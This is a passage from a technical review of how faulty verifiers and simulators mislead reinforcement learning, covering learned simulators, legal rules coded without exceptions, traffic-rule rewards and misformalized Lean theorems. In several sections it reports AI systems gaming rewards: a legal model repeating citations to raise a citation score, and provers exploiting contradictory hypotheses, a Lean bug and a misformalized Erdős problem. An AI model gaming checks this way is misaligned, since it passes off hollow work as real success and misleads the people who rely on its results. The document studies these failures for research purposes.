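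### Training the simulator against a policy

Some simulators are neural networks that learn the physics from recordings. A low average error on recordings is a poor guide to how such a simulator will behave when policies are trained in it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt simulators of a four-legged robot from 10,000 recorded rows of data, none of which contained a fall. The simulators were accurate on recordings they had not been trained on. Policies trained in them fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes in the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in a physics engine. In the learned simulators, these policies' movements had strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of a policy that worked.

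The same problem affects simulators for language agents. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) found that a learned simulator gave the wrong success label to between 4.4 and 14.0 percent of attempts, and that its errors grew as the policy trained inside it.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose to judge a simulator by the policy that it misjudges most. If $M$ is the real environment and $\hat M$ the simulator, they look for

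$$\min_{\hat M}\; \max_{\pi}\; \left|U_\pi(M) - U_\pi(\hat M)\right|$$

where $U_\pi$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$. Because of the absolute value, the objective covers policies that the simulator underrates as well as those it overrates.

Searching for the worst policy directly would be expensive. Dann and colleagues replace the search with an ordinary reinforcement learning task, in which a policy acts in the real environment and earns a reward at each step equal to the simulator's error in predicting that step. They call this task the Error-MDP, after Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards. They prove that

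$$\max_{\pi}\left|U_\pi(M) - U_\pi(\hat M)\right| \leq \gamma L\, U^*_{\text{err}}$$

Here $U^*_{\text{err}}$ is the largest total error that any policy can accumulate, $\gamma$ is the weight given to future rewards, and $L$ limits how sharply the predicted value can change between neighbouring states. If $U^*_{\text{err}}$ is small, the simulator's estimate of a policy's value cannot be far off for any policy.

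Training repeats four steps:

1. A data-collecting policy acts in the real environment and records what happens.
2. A second network, the critic, learns to tell the real next states from the simulated ones.
3. The simulator changes to make them harder to tell apart.
4. The data-collecting policy learns to seek out the places where the critic still finds large errors.

Dann and colleagues first measured prediction error on five control tasks, using initial data chosen to under-represent difficult events such as ground contact. Their method reduced the error in the difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training on that data. The average error fell in four tasks but rose from 0.055 to 0.076 in the fifth, a pendulum, because the simulator lost some accuracy in easy regions.

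In a second experiment, each method had a million steps in the real environment to build its simulator, and a new policy then trained only in that simulator. Policies trained with the new method came close to the best possible reward in all four tasks, while those trained in a conventionally trained simulator, whose data came from a reward-seeking policy, failed in three. The methods differed in both data collection and simulator training, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

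The "real" environment in the second experiment was a simulation in MuJoCo. A million steps on a physical robot would take a long time, and a policy that looks for prediction errors could damage the robot. The method also can't repair every simulator. According to the theory, some error remains if no available version of the simulator matches reality. A neural network could learn static friction from the new data, but an engineer would have to add it to a physics engine that has no term for it.

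### When accuracy gets in the way of learning

In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue that pursuing accurate simulation can itself impede learning. One of their reasons is that teams spend so much effort tuning one simulator to their robot that they have too little left to try another.

Their other reason concerns large robots. A policy sets a target position for each joint, and a motor pulls the joint toward it with a force that depends on the joint's stiffness. When a robot is scaled up by a factor of $c$, the stiffness needed to hold it up grows as $c^4$, but the motors' maximum torque grows only as $c^3$. A robot twice as tall needs 16 times the stiffness but has only 8 times the torque. Early in training the policy tries random targets, and in an accurate simulator these quickly push the motors to their limits, so the policy learns slowly.

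They therefore trained a walking policy for Apollo, a humanoid robot, in an idealized simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits. Alongside it, they trained a model that predicts the robot's next pose. They then trained a second policy to reproduce the predicted poses in a simulator they had checked against the real robot, and ran that policy on the hardware. They give no success rates.

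Other experiments support the point about learning. When Hu and colleagues put the measured static friction directly into their simulator, the robot stood still throughout training, probably because its random early actions could not overcome the friction. In *A Balanced Data Diet*, training on the rod task was stable with a friction coefficient of 2 but not with 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, found that more detailed physics gave worse navigation policies, partly because the simulation was slower and partly because the policies adapted to errors in the added physics. Simple models of the robot's motion built from real data worked better. In contrast, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that realistic physics led to better results on real robots than extreme values for gravity, friction and bounce, and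 that realistic images helped even more.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Truong and colleagues' detailed physics was inaccurate, so their experiment is evidence against detail more than against accuracy. Morgenstein and colleagues' evidence supports using easy physics to find a behaviour, but not to make the final judgement of it, and they still rely on an accurate simulator for the policy they put on the robot. Dann and colleagues don't ask for accuracy everywhere either, as the pendulum result shows. A simulator most needs to be accurate about the behaviour the finished policy will use and the alternatives it might exploit.

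But moving from easy to accurate physics can fail. When Hu and colleagues added static friction to the simulation of a policy trained without it, the policy did not adapt. When they added it in small amounts, the real robot shook so badly that it could hardly stand. They believe the wide range of friction worked because some of the simulated robots had almost none and were easy to learn from, while others had as much as the real one. *A Balanced Data Diet* also tried easier physics, starting in zero gravity and increasing gravity as the policy improved. The policy succeeded in 70.2 percent of simulated attempts at the nut and bolt task, compared with 69.4 percent for one trained under full gravity from the start.

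## Correct answers that are rejected: exceptions missing from legal rules written as code

When the nut-and-bolt reward rejected one correct orientation of the nut, the robot could still earn the reward with the other. A legal rule written as code without a needed exception can do more harm than that, because it may reject the only correct answer and accept a wrong one.

### What training does to a rejected truth

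The effect of a false negative depends on what else the verifier accepts. Suppose a policy chooses among a few possible answers to one question. In an idealized version of training, the probability $p_i$ of each answer changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward, and $t$ is training time in arbitrary units. If the verifier accepts only one answer and the policy gives it with probability $a$, the average reward is also $a$. The equation for that answer becomes $da/dt = a(1-a)$, with the solution

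$$\frac{a(t)}{1-a(t)} = \frac{a(0)}{1-a(0)}\,e^t$$

The odds of the accepted answer therefore grow as $e^t$. All rejected answers shrink in the same proportion, whether they are right or wrong.

Now let the truth start at 0.6, an accepted wrong answer at 0.1, and all other wrong answers at 0.3.

| Time | Truth (rejected) | Wrong answer (accepted) | Other wrong answers (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
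| 0 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.366 | 0.451 | 0.183 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 0.858 | 0.047 |
| 6.8 | 0.007 | 0.990 | 0.003 |

The correct answer starts six times as likely as the accepted answer but becomes the less likely of the two at $t = 1.8$. By the time the accepted answer reaches a probability of 0.99, the correct answer is below 0.01. This low probability also makes the damage hard to undo. If the developer then switched to a perfect verifier and drew 16 responses per question, about nine in ten groups would contain no correct answer, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

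The harm is much smaller if the verifier accepts another correct form of the answer. If the rejected form starts with a share of 0.5, the accepted form with 0.1, and wrong answers with 0.4, the share of correct answers rises from 0.6 to 0.99 by $t = 6.0$, compared with $t = 4.2$ for a perfect verifier. Learning is only slower, as when the models of Egashira and colleagues stopped using a forbidden formatting mark. If the verifier accepts none of the policy's answers to a question, that question has no effect on training, although training on other questions may still change the policy's answer to it.

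Real training differs from this equation in several ways. A policy produces a limited number of responses, so an accepted wrong answer that starts with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than 2 percent of groups of 16, and the correct answer starts to decline later than in the equation. A penalty for drifting from the reference copy may also stop the decline before the correct answer has almost disappeared.

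### Statutes as defaults with exceptions

Legislators usually state a general case and then modify it, often several paragraphs later. *Catala* illustrates this with Section 121 of the US tax code, which covers profit from the sale of a home. A seller who owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the past five years pays no tax on the first $250,000 of profit. For a married couple filing jointly, the limit rises to $500,000 if both spouses lived there long enough, at least one owned it long enough, and neither used the exemption on another home in the previous two years. A surviving spouse can keep the higher limit for two years after the other's death.

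Suppose a qualifying couple makes a profit of $400,000, none of which is taxable. A verifier that applies only the general limit of $250,000 computes a taxable profit of $150,000. It accepts that figure and rejects the correct answer, zero, so training would teach the model to stop giving the correct answer, as in the table above. It is still correct for every couple with a profit of up to $250,000.

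Adding the exception for joint returns leaves the code incomplete. A widow who sells the home 18 months after her husband's death no longer files jointly, so the code would still tax her on $150,000.

The Catala language has a construct for this pattern, called a default:

$$\langle e_1, \ldots, e_n \mid j :\!\!- \; c \rangle$$

Here $c$ is the general result, $j$ is the condition for it, and $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the exceptions. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program returns that exception's value. If two or more apply, it reports a conflict and stops. If none applies, it returns $c$ when $j$ is true and an empty result (a gap) when $j$ is false.

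Four versions of the code for the limit in Section 121 would behave as follows:

| Rules in the code | Single seller | Qualifying couple |
|---|---|---|
| General limit only | $250,000 | $250,000 (wrong) |
| Both limits, neither marked as an exception | $250,000 | Conflict |
| Higher limit only, for couples | Gap | $500,000 |
| General limit, with the higher one as an exception | $250,000 | $500,000 |

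The language catches rules that compete without an order of priority and cases that no rule covers. It cannot catch a missing exception, because the general rule then applies and returns an ordinary value. Someone has to compare the code with the statute to notice the omission. The language makes this easier by letting programmers place each paragraph of code directly below the paragraph of law it translates. When its designers worked through the French family benefits this way, they found a bug in the official implementation.

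Australia's Robodebt scheme used a wrong model of the law to calculate welfare debts. In the second half of the 2010s, the government checked welfare recipients' income by spreading their annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on the income in each fortnight. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and then claimed benefits while out of work seemed to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The government could then demand repayment of money the person did not owe. In 2019 it conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. No AI model was trained on this calculation, but a verifier built on it would accept the false debt and reject the correct answer for anyone with irregular work.

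### Formally checked law as a training reward

In *Closing the Loop*, Armin Heydari and Torben Leowald propose a way to train language models on law with a verifier based on Catala. They have not benchmarked the system. Each training step would work as follows:

1. The policy translates a legal provision into a formal language that extends Catala with obligations, permissions, prohibitions and date arithmetic.
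2. A small checking program, the kernel, confirms that the translation is well formed, covers every input and contains no conflicts.
3. A solver searches for inputs that violate stated constraints, such as "the tax owed is never negative".
4. The translation runs on test cases taken from legal commentary and worked examples.
5. The policy earns full reward if its translation is well formed and passes the tests, partial reward if it is well formed but fails some of them, and none otherwise.

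The kernel certifies only that conclusions follow from the rules in the program, and here the policy writes those rules. Heydari and Leowald still call this a "perfect reward signal" that is "non-gameable in the relevant sense", because a sound verifier cannot reward what it cannot certify.

One of their own examples, calculating deadlines under German law, shows the problem. Suppose an event on 31 January 2026 starts a one-month period. February has no 31st day, so the period would end on 28 February. That is a Saturday, and another provision moves the deadline to the next working day, Monday 2 March. The kernel is supposed to prove for every input that the deadline never falls before the event or before the date computed without the weekend rule. A program that omits the weekend rule returns 28 February, which satisfies both constraints, so it earns full reward if no test case ends on a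 weekend or holiday.

Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this "specification gap" between a law and its formalization, and suggest three ways to narrow it. Tests based on legal commentary would catch the missing weekend rule if a commentator had worked through such a case. Software could generate hundreds of thousands of inputs that exercise both branches of every default, but this is less useful here because a missing exception has no branch to exercise. Experts could also review the code alongside the statute. This is the most direct way to find an omission, unless the exception comes from another statute or a court decision.

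A set of tests can also seem more thorough than it is. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to translate four rules into code. Three of the translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule. One rule required people to leave a room if they were blond or not wearing a tie, but the code required everyone to leave. Three of its four test cases were people who did have to leave, so only one test could reveal the mistake, and Wiles overlooked that test's wrong result at the time. This was a small trial of an old model, and current models make fewer such mistakes, but the weakness of the tests does not depend on the model.

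Even a faithful translation into code leaves the problem of open texture, which means that in some cases it is unsettled whether a legal term applies. In a well-known example from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it covers bicycles and toy cars.

Heydari and Leowald respond with two levels of guarantee. For deadlines, taxes and similar calculations, the kernel certifies the result, given the formalized rules. For open-textured questions, it certifies only that the argument covers every required step in the right order. For example, US courts consider five factors when deciding whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. The kernel would check that an argument addresses all five, while the language model would judge whether the activity is "economic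 in nature". A reward based on this check could teach a model to write complete arguments but not which conclusion is right, because two arguments of the same form with opposite conclusions would receive the same reward.

They also expect the unsettled area to shrink as courts decide more cases. Following the philosopher John Horty, they treat each decision as a ranking of reasons. If a court has banned mopeds from the park because their speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride them for fun, then a fast motor scooter must stay out too. An ambulance raises a reason that no court has weighed, so the earlier decisions leave the question open. Code that states the ban as a default with a list of exceptions would still ban the ambulance, because it applies the default whenever no listed exception fits, even if the exception just hasn't been written yet.

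### Comparing formalizations with a solver

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) developed a method for finding the choices hidden in a legal formalization. They asked nine language models to formalize the same ten provisions of EU law, including parts of the data protection regulation and the AI Act. Each formalization is a tree of yes-or-no conditions that ends in a single legal result, such as "this practice is prohibited".

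The models use different conditions and wording, so another language model first matches the conditions that express the same legal concept. For each pair of formalizations, a solver then lists every combination of facts on which the two give different results, and reduces each combination to the fewest facts that force the disagreement. A language model then turns selected combinations into short stories that a lawyer can judge.

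The clearest disagreement concerns the AI Act's ban on systems that use biometric data, such as facial features, to infer a person's race. The ban has an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement. In simplified form, let $R$ mean that a system infers race, $E$ that the police use it, and $L$ that it works on lawfully acquired data. Two readings of the exception give

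$$\text{prohibited}_A = R \land \lnot E, \qquad \text{prohibited}_B = R \land \lnot(E \land L)$$

On reading A, any use in law enforcement is exempt. On reading B, the data must also be lawfully acquired. The two formulas differ exactly when $R$ and $E$ are true and $L$ is false. In a story for this case, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces, outside the work on lawfully acquired datasets that the exception mentions. Of the nine models' formalizations, four prohibit the system, four allow it, and one does not contain this choice. Legal commentators also disagree. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while civil-society groups argue that the wording supports a narrower reading.

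Such disagreements were common. Of the 360 pairs of formalizations, 304 had enough matched conditions for a useful comparison, and about half of these disagreed on at least one combination of facts. Structural similarity barely predicted disagreement, with a rank correlation of only 0.09 between the overlap of two formalizations and the number of their disagreements. A developer who checks a verifier's code by comparing its structure with another version's could therefore miss large differences in verdicts.

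The solver cannot determine which side is right. In a case about an unfair clause in a gym contract, the disagreement came from an encoding error: one model required two conditions where either was enough. The method's main weakness is that it misses errors the models share, because the solver lists only disagreements. In the same case, two of the models had misread another part of the provision in the same way, and Vernie and Grabmair noticed this only when they read the formalizations. The models were also given each article without related articles, official guidelines or court decisions, where many exceptions are found. Nobody has measured how accurately the conditions were matched.

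### Driving agents and justified exceptions

Driving provides the most direct evidence about trained policies, because researchers have rewarded driving agents for obeying coded traffic rules. However, most training still rewards success at the task without explicitly checking the rules, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

German law generally forbids drivers to cross a solid line, but allows it in certain situations, such as when an obstacle blocks the lane. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of omitting such an exception. It compared two rewards in 1,000 obstacle scenes built in the driving simulator CARLA. The strict reward always applied the full penalty for leaving the lane or the road. The exception-aware reward cut these penalties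 to a tenth near an obstacle but kept the full penalty for collisions. The paper also compared agents that controlled acceleration and steering directly with agents that chose among planned trajectories.

| Agent's choices | Strict reward | Exception-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct controls | Could not handle the scenes | No clear improvement |
| Planned trajectories | Much better | Better still, though some attempts failed |

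Adding the exception helped only once the agent could plan a path around the obstacle. The strict reward, which included 60 points for reaching the end of the route in the right lane, did not train away the correct manoeuvre, since crossing the line could still increase the total reward. A penalty that other rewards can outweigh does less harm than a verdict that gives the correct action no reward. Bogdoll and colleagues give learning curves but no final success rates, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Their reward also used the obstacle's exact position from the simulator, which a real car would not have.

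Later work makes rules more flexible. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework that adds layers of exceptions to base rules so that a monitor can recognize a justified violation. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) base the reward on how closely a car complies. They point out that a yes-or-no rule leaves no room for reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle.

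Huang and colleagues' own rules are incomplete too. One forbids a car from driving faster than traffic in the lanes to its left. They kept the exceptions for queues and congestion but left out some others, because their recordings of German motorways had no ramps or broad lane markings. The omissions do no harm on those recordings, but the same reward could penalize legal driving on a road with ramps.

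In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (November 2026), Dagda, Asodia and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter driving model on three coded checks from the UK Highway Code. The checks cover safe speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. The reward also penalizes deviation from an expert driver's actions. On about 3,600 test images from CARLA, the best of three training methods raised the share of checks passed from 92.9 percent to 97.6 percent. Before this training, the model never slowed down as the give-way check requires, and afterwards it always did.

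The model trained with the best method also drove more cautiously. On straight roads it braked 38.7 percent of the time and accelerated 4 percent of the time, compared with about 30 and 10 percent for the other two methods. The pass rate cannot show whether the extra braking was necessary, because the same checks provided both the reward and the score. The model's throttle settings also moved closer to the expert's, which is some independent evidence in its favour.

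To write the checks, Dagda and colleagues had to make choices that the Highway Code leaves open. They compute a safe following distance by multiplying a basic stopping distance by the largest of several factors for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle. If rain and fog each doubled the distance, their check would require twice the basic distance when both occur. Another programmer might multiply the factors together and require four times the basic distance. A driver who keeps three times the basic distance in rain and fog would pass the first check but fail the second.

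### A reward for authentic citations

Language models sometimes cite statutes that do not exist, so a developer might reward them for citing real ones. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, tested what such a reward teaches. A program compares each citation in the model's reasoning with a database of Chinese law and checks the statute's name, number and quoted text. The reward is the share of citations that pass:

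$$R = \frac{\text{authentic citations}}{\text{all citations}}$$

A response with two authentic citations out of four scores 0.5. If it repeats one of the authentic citations eight more times, it scores 10/12, or 0.83, without citing any additional law.

They started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from examples of legal reasoning. One copy got no further training. A second was trained with the citation reward throughout, plus the main rewards for correct legal answers. For a third, the trainer dropped the citation reward once the model's score on separate legal questions stopped improving, and returned the model to its best earlier state.

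| Measure | No further training | Citation reward throughout | Citation reward dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |
| Score for applying the right statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |

When the citation reward stayed in place throughout training, the model cited almost four times as often and repeated the same statutes, but became neither better nor worse at applying the law. It probably got no worse because the main rewards still favoured correct answers. This report classes the fault as a weak test, because the program could check every citation correctly without testing for relevance or repetition. The schedule that dropped the reward worked better because it used the score on separate questions, which the citation check did not provide.

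The citation check also rejects some correct answers. It accepts a citation only if the quoted content appears word for word in the official text, so an accurate paraphrase counts as a fabrication. This should do little lasting harm, because the model can earn the same reward by quoting. But for a couple with a $400,000 profit, a check that applies the general limit would reject the correct answer however the model worded it.

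### What "wrong" means where lawyers disagree

Model mismatch is defined by comparing a verifier's verdict with the true one, which exists for the couple's tax and the German deadline. Informed readers disagree about the police system that infers race, and may keep disagreeing until a court decides. A verifier that adopts either reading is wrong to treat the question as settled, even if that reading may be correct.

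Training makes this mistake worse. Suppose a policy gives each reading half of the time, as the eight models did taken together. If the verifier accepts only reading A, the probability of that reading rises from 0.5 to 0.99 by $t = 4.6$ under the idealized equation, although the law has not changed. If a court later chose reading B, the developer would have to restore an answer that the policy had almost stopped giving.

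Some programming languages for law can represent such disagreements. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes one called s(LAW), which returns several answers depending on how the reader resolves an ambiguity. A verifier based on it could accept either reading. In the idealized equation, accepted answers then keep their relative shares, so a policy that gave the two readings equally often would continue to do so. It would still not learn to point out the disagreement. To teach that, the verifier would have to accept only responses that identify the question as unsettled, and someone would have to decide which questions to treat this way.

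That list would also depend on the jurisdiction and the date. Heydari and Leowald mention a US case about whether a dredge, a floating machine for digging underwater, legally counts as a vessel. A federal appeals court treated the question as settled because it had already ruled that a similar construction platform was not a vessel. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the dredge was a vessel. A verifier that correctly encoded the appeals court's precedent would have rejected the answer the Supreme Court later gave.

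## Confident wrong verdicts: valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof, so a proof it accepts is correct, apart from rare programming errors like the kernel bug of July 2026. But the proof is of a formal statement, which a person or a program translated from the original question. If the translation changes the question's meaning, the statement is a misformalization, and Lean will still accept a valid proof of it.

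### What the kernel certifies

Let $x$ be the question, $s$ its formal statement and $\pi$ the policy's proof. Lean's kernel accepts $\pi$ if it derives $s$ by the rules of Lean's logic. The true verdict has a second condition:

$$V(x,\pi) = 1 \iff \pi \text{ proves } s$$

$$V^*(x,\pi) = 1 \iff \pi \text{ proves } s \text{ and } s \text{ says what } x \text{ means}$$

The kernel cannot check the second condition because $x$ is a question in ordinary language. Misformalization is therefore a model mismatch in which the logic is right but the question is encoded incorrectly.

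### Subtraction that stops at zero

In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another must give a natural number, so any result that would be negative becomes 0. For example, 2 − 3 = 0. This convention is consistent, but it can change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give an example from FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems. The set $M$ contains $a^2+1$ for every positive whole number $a$, and the set $N$ contains $b^2-4b+5$ for every positive whole number $b$. The second formula equals $(b-2)^2+1$, so $N$ consists of 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. $M$ has the same numbers except 1, and the task is to prove that $M$ lies strictly inside $N$. The Lean version calculates in natural numbers:

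| $b$ | True value of $b^2-4b+5$ | Value in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In Lean, $N$ starts at 5, so the number 2 belongs to $M$ but not to $N$. The statement is now false, and $N$ lies inside $M$ instead. No proof exists, so even a policy that fully understands the original problem earns no reward.

### Hypotheses that contradict each other

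A theorem's conclusion holds whenever its hypotheses do. If the hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. Suppose they imply that P is both true and false. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true for any statement Q. But P is also false, so Q must be true.

An early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, contained such a theorem. It concerns an endless word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period $N$, where $N$ is greater than $2^n$. The task is to show that at least $n$ fragments of the word have a certain property. To express "minimal", the Lean statement said that no number smaller than $N$ is a period. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce a model's proof, which takes four steps:

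1. $N$ is greater than $2^n$, so 0 is smaller than $N$.
2. By hypothesis, 0 is therefore not a period.
3. Shifting a word by zero letters leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period.
4. The hypotheses contradict each other, so the conclusion follows.

The proof establishes nothing about fragments of words. The fix is to state that no *positive* number smaller than $N$ is a period, and the CombiBench developers have since corrected the statement.

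### How often statements go wrong

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, mostly from research mathematics, including 1,642 open problems. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in it, which the paper sorts into three levels and six types. At the translation level, the original text is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version departs from it. At the underspecified level, the text omits something experts take for granted. At the source level, the text itself does not match what its author intended.

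| Level | Type | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced bracket changes what a limit applies to |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | A definition requires all coefficients of a polynomial to be odd, including the endless zeros above its degree |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | The Lean version omits a hypothesis that is in the text |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention | 23 | The text means "for all large enough numbers" without saying so |
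| Source | Reporting | 15 | "At most" disappears when a later publication repeats the problem |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | The published problem lacks an upper bound that it needs |

Translation accounts for 252 of the 291 errors. These counts include only errors that someone noticed, and errors in the source text are probably harder to notice. A Lean expert can check a translation by comparing it with the source, but needs to know the subject to suspect an error in the source.

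A separate audit gives a better idea of how often statements are unfaithful. The maintainers checked a fixed sample of 100 statements, half solved research problems and half simpler supporting statements, and found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had a slightly different meaning but were no easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

In June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues published an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks in 13 released versions, with 10,318 statements in total. Their programs look for risky patterns and then try to prove that the risk does not arise, for example that a divisor is never zero. They report a finding only if that proof fails. The audit produced 4,833 findings, of which these were the largest groups and the most serious ones:

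| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 |
| Natural-number subtraction that may stop at zero | 796 |
| Functions such as the square root, possibly outside their domain | 540 |
| Whole-number division that drops a remainder | 538 |
| Facts declared as axioms | 199 |
| Statements with a counterexample | 79 |

Most findings are warnings. The researchers examined 55 of them by hand and confirmed 42 as real problems. Only 398 findings come with a machine-checked certificate that the statement is faulty, and half of these are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. Lean takes an axiom as true without proof, so a prover can cite it instead of proving anything. The totals count a problem several times if it appears in several versions, so dividing 4,833 by 10,318 does not give an error rate.

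The oldest of the five benchmarks, miniF2F, has 488 competition problems. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared its formal and informal statements by hand and found discrepancies in more than half. Sixteen formal statements were unprovable, and others were much easier than the original problems. One problem defines an operation $a * b = a^b + b^a$ and asks for $2 * 6$, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a version whose Lean statement is just $2^6 + 6^2 = 100$.

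### What a misstated theorem teaches a prover

The effect on training depends on the kind of misstatement. If a statement is false, every attempt at a proof fails, so the policy learns nothing from it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers trained by reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, on 20 faulty statements that nobody could prove. Neither solved any. After the statements were corrected by hand, DeepSeek-Prover solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. Such faulty statements waste computation in training and lower scores in testing, but they don't cause wrong proofs to be rewarded.

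A policy can earn reward by exploiting a formal statement that is too weak or has contradictory hypotheses. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at the theorem about periodic words, whose hypotheses contradict each other. Four attempts find the contradiction, and twelve try to prove the real result and fail. Only the four are rewarded, so the update makes the policy more likely to look for a contradiction first. Doing this on a correctly stated theorem finds nothing but does little harm, so training puts little pressure on the policy to stop.

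A valid proof of the intended theorem would usually earn full reward on the weaker statement too, perhaps after a small change. Weak statements therefore resemble the leaky programming tests that did little harm in Zhang's experiment, as long as the policy can produce real proofs. On very hard problems it rarely can, and when it can't, training reinforces only the shortcut.

None of these studies deliberately trained a prover on misstated theorems, so the size of the effect is unknown. The closest evidence comes from a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20, where a command called `apply?` could make Lean report success for a theorem that had never reached the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, and they warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. These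 proofs show that a trained prover produced the exploit, but they don't show that it learned the exploit through training.

The risk is greater if the system also writes the formal statement. Ospanov and colleagues combined models that translate problems into Lean with models that prove them. With the best pair, Lean accepted a proof for 77.5 percent of the test problems, but only 49.2 percent had an accepted proof of a statement close enough to the original competition problem. On a corrected version of the benchmark, the two figures for the same pair were 74.2 and 69.7 percent. These models were not trained together. If a trainer rewarded the pair only for proofs that Lean accepts, translating a hard problem into an easy one would reliably earn the reward.

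### Three Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. AI systems have solved some of them. Three early cases, all involving Harmonic's prover Aristotle, differ in what the accepted proof established. These cases concern Aristotle's use after training, not the training itself.

Problem 480 is a plain misformalization. It concerns an infinite sequence of numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ between 0 and 1, and asks whether infinitely many pairs $m, n$ satisfy

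$$|x_{m+n} - x_m| \leq \frac{1}{\sqrt5\, n}$$

The Lean version required $m \neq 0$ where it should have required $n \neq 0$. If $n$ is 0, the left side is $|x_m - x_m| = 0$. The right side is also 0, because Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the inequality holds for every nonzero $m$. This gives infinitely many pairs. The mathematical physicist John Baez describes Aristotle's result as a trivial proof that exploited a formalization error.

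Problem 124 is less clear. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count it as a misformalization that nobody noticed until the AI found an easy proof. Bloom gave a different account in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion opened by Nguyễn (2025). Erdős had published a harder version of the question in a joint paper of 1996 and an easier one in two problem collections of 1997. Aristotle correctly proved the easier version, and the proof appears to have no bearing on the harder one. Bloom speculates that Erdős may have meant the harder version throughout and miswritten it. The Lean statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis, but according to *Formal Conjectures*, the proof didn't use it. Bloom's account fits the evidence better, since the proof answers a question that Erdős published.

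In problem 728, the fault lay in the published question. It asks for whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $n$ such that

$$a!\,b! \;\text{ divides }\; n!\,(a+b-n)!$$

while $a+b-n$ is larger than a constant times $\log n$, and $a$ and $b$ are larger than $\varepsilon n$. For any $\varepsilon$ below 1, a solution is $a = b = n$. Both sides are then $n!\,n!$, and $a+b-n$ equals $n$, which exceeds any multiple of $\log n$ once $n$ is large enough. Tao, the mathematician Terence Tao, noted that the original wording allowed such unwanted solutions.

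Users of the website worked out what Erdős had probably meant. In January 2026, after feedback on a first attempt, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved a version without the trivial solutions. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, gives the theorem. For any $0 < C_1 < C_2$ and $0 < \varepsilon < 1/2$, infinitely many triples satisfy the divisibility condition with $a$ and $b$ between $\varepsilon n$ and $(1-\varepsilon)n$, and with

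$$C_1 \log n < a+b-n < C_2 \log n$$

The case $a = b = n$ violates both new upper limits. So problem 728 ended with a real solution, which Tao said was in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and mathematicians graded 200 of its most promising answers as right or wrong. Of these, 137 had fundamental errors and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the intended question. Most of the other 50 missed it because the agent had not received the relevant notation or definitions. The answers were in ordinary language and were not checked in Lean, but a Lean proof of any of the 50 would have confirmed only that it was technically correct.

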